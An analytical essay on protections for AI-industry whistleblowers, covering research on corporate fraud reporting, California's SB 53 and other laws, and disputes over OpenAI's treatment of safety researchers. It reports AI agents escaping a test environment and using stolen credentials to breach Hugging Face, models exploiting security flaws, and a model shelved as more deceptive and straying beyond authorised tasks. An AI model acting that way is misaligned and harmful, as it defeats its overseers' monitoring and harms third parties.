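In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than either auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said the company had dismissed them, pushed them out or changed their duties for exposing the fraud.

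Money seems to have made employees more willing to take the risk. Under the False Claims Act, a person who sues a company for cheating the American government can keep part of what the government recovers. Such suits are common in health care because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in industries where the Act rarely applies. But health care differs from other industries in many ways, and these figures cover only frauds that somebody discovered.

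Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, came closer to isolating the effect of money. They studied False Claims Act suits around court decisions that changed how much whistleblowers could expect to gain. Stronger incentives brought more lawsuits. The government investigated for longer and joined a larger share of them, and a larger share settled. Both shares should have fallen if rewards had mainly attracted people with nothing to report.

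Rewards may also deter wrongdoing. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 introduced payments for people who report securities violations to the SEC. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies newly exposed to the threat of paid whistleblowers with companies that already faced a similar threat under state laws. They estimated that fraud became 12% to 22% less likely in the newly exposed companies, relative to the others. Nobody can observe all fraud, so the estimate depends on how well the study's measures capture it.

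Jaron Wilde (2017) found a similar effect in individual companies, in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness*. After employees filed complaints with the US Department of Labor, their companies became less likely to misreport their finances, and less aggressive in avoiding tax, than similar companies without complaints. The difference lasted at least two years. The companies may have had other reasons to reform, such as a change of management, so the complaints may not explain the whole difference.

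The evidence for internal hotlines is weaker but still favourable. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million hotline reports from about a thousand American companies. Companies whose staff used the hotline more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. Like the hospital units in Edmondson's study, these companies seem to have had more reports because people were willing to talk. But good management could explain both the greater number of reports and the smaller settlements.

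An engineer who warns about a safety risk is in a harder position than an accountant who has found a false invoice, because the engineer is warning about harm that hasn't happened and may never happen. None of these studies measured whether protection or payment leads to more such warnings.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers a wider range of wrongdoing. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers and researched each for roughly 90 to 180 minutes. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Fraud was the most common subject, followed by safety violations.

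Employers or others retaliated in 57% to 67% of the cases. The lower figure assumes no retaliation where the record is unclear, and the higher one assumes retaliation. Between 20% and 30% of the whistleblowers lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of about half, although it helped a few. Only four of the 30 tried to stay anonymous, and two of them were later exposed.

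Beri and Baker warn against treating these cases as typical. Their sample contains only people who succeeded in exposing something, and it favours famous people, who are less likely to have been anonymous. The retaliation figure could be too high because journalists like stories about persecuted whistleblowers, or too low because someone whom an employer silenced early would never have become famous. Even a random sample of 30 would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

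The cases are more useful for showing how whistleblowing unfolds. Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they said, about as many as had feared retaliation, and a law that only forbids retaliation does not address that doubt.

### Do rewards bring false, disloyal or late reports?

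The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people. A critic whom Beri and Baker cite says it has only 30 to 50 employees to sort the tips, which comes to about 500 or more tips per employee. Rewards attract many reports that lead nowhere, though most of those are probably mistaken or trivial rather than dishonest.

Useless tips waste time, but they do more harm when the regulator believes them, because companies then have less reason to obey the rules. Suppose a company would gain 30 by breaking a rule, the fine is 100, and the regulator catches half of the companies that break it. If false reports also lead to fines for 5% of the companies that obey, obeying lowers the expected fine from 50 to 5. That saves the company 45, which is more than the 30 it would gain by breaking the rule, so it obeys. If false reports lead to fines for 25% of obedient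 companies, obeying saves only 25, so the company breaks the rule. A reward scheme therefore needs enough skilled investigators to reject bad tips, and in AI cases they would need to understand the models.

Companies also object that rewards encourage staff to bypass internal channels. That would matter because a supervisor can stop a release the same afternoon, while a regulator may need months. Half of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample started internally, but this is weak reassurance because only four used a procedure that could have paid them. The SEC lets people report internally first and keep the date of that report, provided they reach the SEC within 120 days. Managers probably also have more reason to take an internal report seriously when the employee could be paid for going to a regulator.

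Another worry is that payment could replace moral motives for reporting. This matters because at least 87% of the whistleblowers in the sample seemed to act partly for moral reasons. A review by Wallmeier (2023), which Beri and Baker cite, found that experiments on this question conflict, but that rewards make people more likely to report overall.

For AI safety, I think the timing of rewards is a bigger problem. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects using their information. Under a similar rule, an engineer whose warning stopped a dangerous release would get nothing, because there would be no violation to penalize, while one who waited until after the release might get a reward. In Levitt and Snyder's model, the leader avoids this problem by paying for the warning itself. A safety regulator could pay a fixed sum for any warning that independent experts judge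 to be sound, whatever happens afterward.

The rewards would also have to be large. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to about 444 whistleblowers by mid-2025, or roughly $5 million each. The highest fine under California's AI safety law is $1 million per violation, so the SEC's rates of 10% to 30% would yield $100,000 to $300,000. Even the whole fine would be less than the nearly $2 million in shares that one former OpenAI researcher risked to keep his freedom to speak. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a larger percentage than the SEC does, unless the fines are high enough.

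### California's SB 53

Most companies that train the most capable American models are based in California, so the state's law matters most to their staff. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and offers no rewards. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

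Its special protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety tester clearly qualifies, but an engineer who builds training software and happens to find a problem may not. Contractors do not qualify. An earlier draft covered contractors and unpaid advisers, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI.

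These employees can report a violation of the Act, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of these ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
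- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" the claim. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues in similar roles who have the authority to investigate or fix the problem, but it does not list journalists.

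Large companies must also run an internal channel that lets these employees report anonymously. The company must update an employee who files a report on its investigation every month, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share the report with that person.

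This channel makes it harder for middle managers to suppress a warning, but it does less to protect the reporter from the leader, because the company runs it. If a report does not accuse the chief executive, the chief executive may read it within three months and, in a small team, guess who wrote it. A quarterly report to directors may also come too late to affect a release due next week.

An employee can use the anonymous channel with only a good-faith belief that something is dangerous, but must have reasonable cause for that belief to be covered by the ban on retaliation. Someone with an honest hunch might therefore be entitled to use the channel but have no clear protection under the Act if the company identifies them.

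The remedies are stronger. In court, the employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway, which makes it harder to blame poor performance. A judge can order the company to stop the punishment while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other staff. An appeal does not suspend such an order, so the company cannot just wait for the employee to run out of money. If the employee wins, the judge can also make the company pay their legal fees.

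From January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed. The summaries may give the first official indication of how often people use the law. A low number would be as hard to interpret as low use of the State Department's Dissent Channel.

### Dangers that break no law

California's general whistleblower statute protects all employees, but only when they report violations of a law or regulation. Many of the dangers that worry AI staff involve no illegal conduct, as current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in a 2024 open letter. Legislators usually write safety rules after an accident has shown what to forbid, and the most capable AI models are too new for that to have happened.

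Bullock and Arnold give the example of a company whose tests show that its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think users can easily bypass, misrepresents the test results and releases the model. When they wrote this in 2025, it was highly uncertain whether the company would have broken any law, so an employee who told the government might have had no protection.

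SB 53 closes part of this gap. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so lying about the results could now be a violation. It also requires large companies to publish and follow a safety framework, a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A company that violates its framework breaks the law, so the general statute protects any California employee who reports the violation, including people outside the safety team. Kodama and Chen (2026) confirm this reading in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies.

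This makes a leader's promise credible in an unusually direct way, because an ordinary employee can report a breach without proving that anyone was in danger. But it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can revise its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could remove a test from the framework before skipping it, and its staff would then have no broken promise to report.

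The law also leaves out many serious dangers. In the example above, Bullock and Arnold imagined tens of millions of dollars in damage, far below the $1 billion threshold. LawAI describes a model that gives terrorists excellent help with conventional explosives. That could kill hundreds of people, but conventional explosives are not on the law's list of weapons and were not in the earlier draft either.

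SB 53 also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's federal contract. An engineer who fears that the government will use a model dangerously but legally cannot rely on the Act's protection for reporting dangers. The law may therefore give the least protection to people building the systems that add most to a government's own power.

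Some legislators already use broader wording. American federal employees, for example, can report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" without identifying a broken law or counting potential deaths. But the danger still has to be reasonably definite. Engineers who only suspect a problem, as Rocha did, might not fit any wording well until they have evidence.

### Contracts, shares and trade secrets

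A right to report does little for employees who think they have signed it away. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, that broad confidentiality agreements discourage reporting even when courts would not enforce them, because employees do not know the agreements are unenforceable. The SEC therefore treats imposing such an agreement as a violation in itself, and one company has paid $18 million in penalties.

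SB 53 likewise forbids AI companies to make contracts that prevent safety staff from making protected reports. LawAI had criticised the earlier draft for banning silencing "policies" without mentioning individual contracts, and the final text mentions both. However, the Act fines companies for failing to publish documents, report incidents, tell the truth about risks or follow their own safety frameworks, but not for silencing contracts or retaliation. The employee may therefore have to go to court first.

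Shares give AI companies further leverage over their employees. Much of employees' pay is in shares that they can often sell only when the company arranges a sale. A company could keep a critic employed but exclude them from the next sale, or cancel shares they have already earned. Sayidali and colleagues think it unclear whether the proposed federal protections would treat this as retaliation, and suggest adding a sentence to say that it is. They advocate for whistleblowers, and one of them, Koch, runs an organisation that supports whistleblowers. But the proposal is ambiguous on this point, and a court could take years to settle it.

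Trade secrets create another difficulty for people who report dangers that aren't illegal. A federal law protects employees from lawsuits and prosecution if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. Technical evidence that a model is dangerous will often be a trade secret. An engineer might therefore have a protected right to report a lawful danger and still worry that the company could sue over test results attached to the report.

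### One engineer and a skipped evaluation

Suppose an engineer at a large AI company discovers that it is about to release a model without testing whether the model can carry out cyberattacks on its own. She does not know what the test would have shown. She wants to tell the authorities, and her protection depends heavily on where she works.

In California, she should first check whether her company's published framework promised this evaluation. If it did, she can report the omission as a violation whatever her job is. If it did not, she has to base her report on the danger itself, which only safety staff can do under SB 53. Even then, she may not have reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger, because without the test nobody knows how dangerous the model is. She would be better protected if the company had run the test and ignored an alarming result.

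The European Union starts from a better position, because its AI Act requires companies to evaluate the most capable models. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. But according to Kodama and Chen, the directive applies to employees whose contracts are under EU law, so it probably wouldn't protect an engineer in San Francisco on an American contract.

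She might get some from the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Signatories promise not to retaliate against "any person" who gives the authorities information from their work about systemic risks and has reasonable grounds to believe it. The promise covers contractors and applies even if no law was broken. The EU's AI Office also takes reports through an online tool. But the Code is voluntary, and Meta has not signed it. A right to sue would also be more useful to a dismissed engineer than a company's commitment to a regulator.

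New York's RAISE Act will require large companies to publish and follow a safety framework from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original bill protected employees and contractors who reported AI risks, but legislators removed that protection. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, explained the removal by saying that the state's labour law already covered most or all of the same conduct.

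AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) lists employee protections among the amendments, but Bores's explanation seems the better evidence. The omission may matter little in practice, because New York's labour law already protects employees who report some dangers, even when no law has been broken. The engineer could use that law now if she had good evidence of danger, and from January she could also cite a breach of the framework.

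Illinois reaches a similar result in a different way. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses California's definition of a covered employee. But companies do not have to publish and follow a framework until January 2028, so skipping a promised evaluation in 2027 would not by itself violate that duty. Lying about it could still violate the ban on false statements.

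The engineer could still use the state's older Whistleblower Act, which covers employees in every industry and requires only a "good faith belief" that the employer's conduct breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger. That is probably the easiest standard for her to meet, since she would not need to show a risk to 50 people. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* notes that the new AI law creates no right for individuals to sue but amends the Whistleblower Act to cover good-faith reports of violations. The older law may therefore protect her better than the AI law.

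Congress had not settled on a national rule for AI whistleblowers by late August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues described three proposals. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

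Grassley's bill would protect reports of violations and of substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and go to federal court if the department did not act. The remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, and employees could not sign these rights away, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The defence amendment would also cover contractors. But Bullock and Arnold expect the bill would not protect reports of highly speculative harms, and if nobody ran an evaluation, the engineer might have little more than speculation to report.

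| Rules | Status | If the company had promised the evaluation | If no law or promise required it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force | Any employee can report a violation | Only safety staff, with reasonable cause to believe in a catastrophic danger |
| European Union | Code in force; directive due to apply from August 2026 | Staff on EU contracts can report a breach of the AI Act | Companies that signed the Code promise not to retaliate over reports of systemic risk |
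| New York | Labour law in force; RAISE Act from January 2027 | A reportable violation from January 2027 | Labour law may apply if there is evidence of danger |
| Illinois | Whistleblower Act in force; AI law from January 2027 | A reportable violation from January 2028 | Any employee with a good-faith belief in a substantial and specific danger |
| Federal bill | Proposal as of August 2026 | Protection if breaking the promise also broke a law | Protection for evidence of a substantial and specific danger |

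Legislators could help the engineer most by protecting reports that a company has skipped or weakened a safety test, even if no one can yet show that the model is dangerous. She can observe whether the company did this. Such a rule would also remove the advantage that a company now gains from not testing for danger, since the lack of evidence can weaken her legal position.

Even a well-written law may become harder to enforce as AI replaces more workers. A judge has good reason to be suspicious if a company dismisses only one of its ten engineers and that engineer had complained. But if the company replaces nine of the ten with AI systems, the engineer who complained would probably have lost the job anyway. California's rule would still require clear and convincing evidence of that, and a judge could ask why the company chose to keep the tenth engineer. However, an order to reinstate someone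 helps them much less if their team no longer exists.

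## How AI companies have treated employees who raised safety concerns

Until California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, AI companies largely decided for themselves how to treat employees who warned of danger. OpenAI employees who resigned before May 2024 had to give up either their freedom to criticise the company or shares they had already earned.

### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn

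OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study from an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, traces the practice to 2017 and cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed.

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on forecasting at OpenAI for two years and resigned in April 2024. He refused to sign the company's exit agreement because he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say. The shares he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets valued them at $1.7 million to $2 million. He described his choice in an online comment on 11 May, and on 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper published details of the exit agreements in Vox. OpenAI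 contacted him within three hours. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity.

OpenAI then dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit agreement and released former employees from it, unless the ban applied to both sides. Altman apologised and said he had not known that the company could take back shares. Vox reported that OpenAI's senior leaders, including Altman, had known about that provision and approved it. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, removed similar terms from its severance agreements that summer and said it would not enforce the old ones.

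OpenAI kept the agreements secret for about seven years, but gave up the threat to people's shares a day after Vox described them. Concern for reputation restrains a leader from retaliating only if other people find out about the retaliation, and the agreement stopped those who signed it from telling anyone. Kokotajlo ended the secrecy by refusing to sign, but he had to risk most of his family's wealth without knowing whether he would get it back.

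On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024), they wanted researchers to be able to raise concerns internally and publicly without fear of retaliation. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, set up anonymous reporting, support open criticism, and not punish employees who share confidential information about risks.

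Six of the letter's 13 signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only one who signed by name while working for a company the letter was about. He still runs a research team there, and two other signatories now work at Anthropic, so speaking out did not end their careers. But several companies wanted to hire these researchers. A contractor, or an engineer whose work AI could soon do, would have taken a greater risk by signing.

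OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to an anonymous hotline opened about two months earlier. In July, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements illegally kept staff from warning regulators. Five senators then asked Altman about the agreements, as Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* recounts. The SEC has not said publicly whether it acted.

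Another letter to Altman that year, from Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, concerned a test of GPT-4 that Microsoft ran in India in 2022. Microsoft tested the then-unreleased model in its Bing search engine before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. According to the letter, Microsoft denied this at first and admitted it only after a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

### Written policies and earlier disputes

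OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy prohibits retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. AIWI's preliminary review found that the ban on retaliation might be only a voluntary promise, and that it was unclear how independent the people handling reports were of executives, lawyers and human resources staff. OpenAI also gave no assurance about attorney-client privilege, which might let it keep the findings of an internal investigation out of court.

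As of January 2026, no other major AI company had published its full policy, although Anthropic had shared details and promised to publish the rest. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, scored companies on whether they say clearly that secrecy agreements cannot stop staff from reporting safety problems. Anthropic received 10 out of 10, and OpenAI and Google received 7. Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) received 0 because they had disclosed no such protection. They may have made private promises to their staff, but outsiders could not hold them to those promises without seeing them.

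These scores measure what companies write, which may differ from what they do. OpenAI was the most open about its policy, but employees have publicly disputed several of its dismissals. In April 2024 it fired researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* cites a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report that the company had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Outsiders cannot tell who was right in either case.

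OpenAI has also lost safety leaders through resignations and reorganisations. It closed three safety teams between May 2024 and February 2026, according to The Next Web. It had promised one of them, the Superalignment team, a fifth of its computing power. Jan Leike, who had led that team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Closing a safety team breaks up a group whose job includes reporting bad news, even if the company has other reasons for reorganising.

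### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in search of information for a task.

*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report based partly on two OpenAI employees' e-mails. Months before the incident, the employees told top executives they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

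The employees complained that the executives had ignored them, and the opening of the Times article does not mention any punishment. They had already spoken up, as had the Israeli analysts and sentries who raised the alarm before October 2023, so a promise not to retaliate would have made little difference. A rule requiring executives to get an independent answer to such a warning before testing continued might have helped more.

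*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several signs, weeks before the breach, that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their testing environments. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said in late October that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the events. This supports the two employees' view that monitoring was a weak point, although an attack is easier to detect when the people who build the monitor already know what it looked like.

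### A petition, a resignation and a shelved model

After the breach, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. It is hard to retaliate against 394 people at once, and a company that tried would lose many of the staff it needs. The signers could have been the beginning of what Myerson calls a strong court, a group of supporters who can act together against a leader who breaks a promise.

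But the petition asked for a change across the whole industry, and some executives of leading AI companies were also calling for a slower pace. Signing it did not require telling a particular executive that next week's release was unsafe. The signatories also did not promise to resign if OpenAI punished a colleague. Such a promise would have made them a threat to any leader who punished one.

In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months to warn the public about AI, giving up his equity. He wrote on X that the people developing AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity this decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Two of them, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, used their own names, which suggests they did not expect Anthropic to fire them for it.

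Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. But one senior Democrat told Solender, on condition of anonymity, that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility. Giving up shares showed only that Coxon was sincere. Technical details about a particular model might have persuaded more sceptics, but a former employee who reveals them risks a lawsuit.

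OpenAI did act on some bad news that month. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

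Several things may explain why this warning succeeded when the earlier e-mails failed. The test results gave executives evidence about a particular model, and OpenAI already had a standard to compare them with. Nobody had to volunteer a suspicion, because running the tests was somebody's job. The two employees, by contrast, had asked for more monitoring before anything had visibly gone wrong. By September, the breach had made the danger much harder to dismiss, and politicians and journalists were watching. The shelving therefore shows that OpenAI's leaders would delay a product when a scheduled test went badly, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so because one engineer was worried.

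### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

On 1 October 2026, three days after news of the shelved model, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The newspaper later identified them, citing anonymous sources, as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

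All three worked on AI safety and alignment. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Wang had co-led a programme that sets out the evidence that a model is safe, and had coined the term "pacing", which the petition later used. They had also argued that companies should keep their models' chains of thought readable. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which people can check for signs that the model is planning something harmful.

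A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time. They made these points:

- They were not the source for an article in The Information about supposed new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and they did not know who was. The article had harmed their own work on getting companies to limit such designs.
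- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, an outside nonprofit that was investigating the breach. The company was still developing its policies for such an investigation, and he made every effort to follow them as they stood.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He coordinated with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
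- Wang had permission to use an executive's e-mail account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident because her inbox mixed the two accounts. She told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.
- They had heard rumours that they had shared a memo meant for the board. Nobody at OpenAI had raised this with them, so they had had no chance to respond.

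NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes all three researchers on the reasons OpenAI gave for firing them. Korbak wrote on X that the company gave him one reason, the way he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He said he had never shared any, and called the firings "pretextual". Wang said the reason given to her was the executive's e-mail.

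OpenAI replied on 9 October that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), and that the researchers had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that they had violated policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations to keep models monitorable, bring in outside evaluators as promised, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

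The two accounts are partly compatible. Balesni acknowledges sharing documents but says he had removed the sensitive parts, so he and OpenAI could agree about what he sent but disagree about whether it was still confidential. Korbak's defence depends on what the rules were at the time. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say it was still writing some of them. Both could be true if the company had clear rules about model designs but was improvising them for an unprecedented investigation.

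A later Free Press Journal report, retelling a Wall Street Journal story, says OpenAI began looking for a leak after a September article about the design of a new Astra model. That month, its security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that worked on the breach investigation with METR. OpenAI reportedly found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him.

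Disappearing messages are poor evidence for either side. Someone leaking secrets might use them, but so might someone who values privacy or worries about a stolen phone. Once the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to prove whether there was a leak. Whatever the chats contained, other employees have learned that the company may ask to look at their personal phones when it suspects a leak. An employee who wanted an outside expert's advice about a danger would now have to take that into account.

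OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish its evidence, since doing so could reveal the information it wanted to protect, and employers often avoid discussing former staff in public. But Balesni invited the company to put its concerns to the three researchers in writing, which it could have done privately, and predicted that it would not. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had carried out "a thorough investigation", but the company has not publicly named any independent person who reviewed the findings.

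### Confidentiality and unclear rules

AI companies do need to keep secrets. A rival could copy an unpublished model design, and a hostile government could use it. Details of how an agent broke out of a test environment could help others do the same, and may include private information about the companies it attacked. OpenAI also had reason for alarm. Weeks before the dismissals, police arrested one of its engineers, a Saudi national, on suspicion of bugging a room where executives met.

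Secrecy can also help people inside a company speak honestly. Engineers who expect their messages to appear in the press will write more carefully, and executives may share sensitive test results with fewer people. The researchers themselves said that the article in The Information undermined their safety work. A company that never punished leaks would probably find it harder to have candid discussions.

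But safety researchers may need to talk to outsiders as part of their job, and an unclear rule can deter them from having even the permitted conversations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher could have ten useful conversations with outside experts, nine of which the company would allow. Each conversation is worth 1 to the researcher and dismissal would be a loss of 100, so the researcher will risk a conversation only if the chance of dismissal is below 1%. That chance is 0.1% for an allowed conversation and 20% for the forbidden one. If the rule is clear, the researcher has only the nine allowed conversations. A researcher who can't tell which one is forbidden faces an average chance of dismissal of about 2.1% per conversation, and so has none of them.

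A dismissal can have this effect even if it was justified. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI is "left guessing where the line is". Employees who know only that colleagues who talked to METR lost their jobs, and not the specific reason, such as a leaked design, may stop talking to METR. The law does little to reassure them, since California's SB 53 does not list private evaluators among the recipients of protected reports.

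Unexplained dismissals can also make staff distrust an honest company. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 20 use secrecy rules as a pretext for firing critics and 80 are honest. In a given year, six of the 20 fire an outspoken safety researcher on this pretext, and four of the 80 fire one for a real violation. An employee who hears of one of these dismissals and knows nothing else should therefore think it 60% likely to be a pretext, although only 20% of the companies use pretexts.

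An independent review could repair much of this damage. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the real violations but also accept 15% of the pretexts. They would then confirm 3.6 of the 4 honest dismissals and 0.9 of the 6 pretexts, so the chance that a confirmed dismissal was a pretext would fall to 20%. An honest company therefore has more to gain from such a review than one hiding a pretext. The reviewers could sign secrecy agreements and publish only their conclusion.

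### Questions from Congress

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Constantin reports that they sent 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

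They also brought up the warnings the two employees had given before the Hugging Face breach. Members of Congress, like company heads, depend on what others choose to tell them. Casar had written to OpenAI before, and its reply on 31 August had not mentioned the warnings. The public learned of them a month later from The New York Times.

The lawmakers said OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and they wanted the pause to continue until independent oversight was in place. The pause is further evidence that the company sometimes acts on bad news, although the breach was already a public scandal by then.

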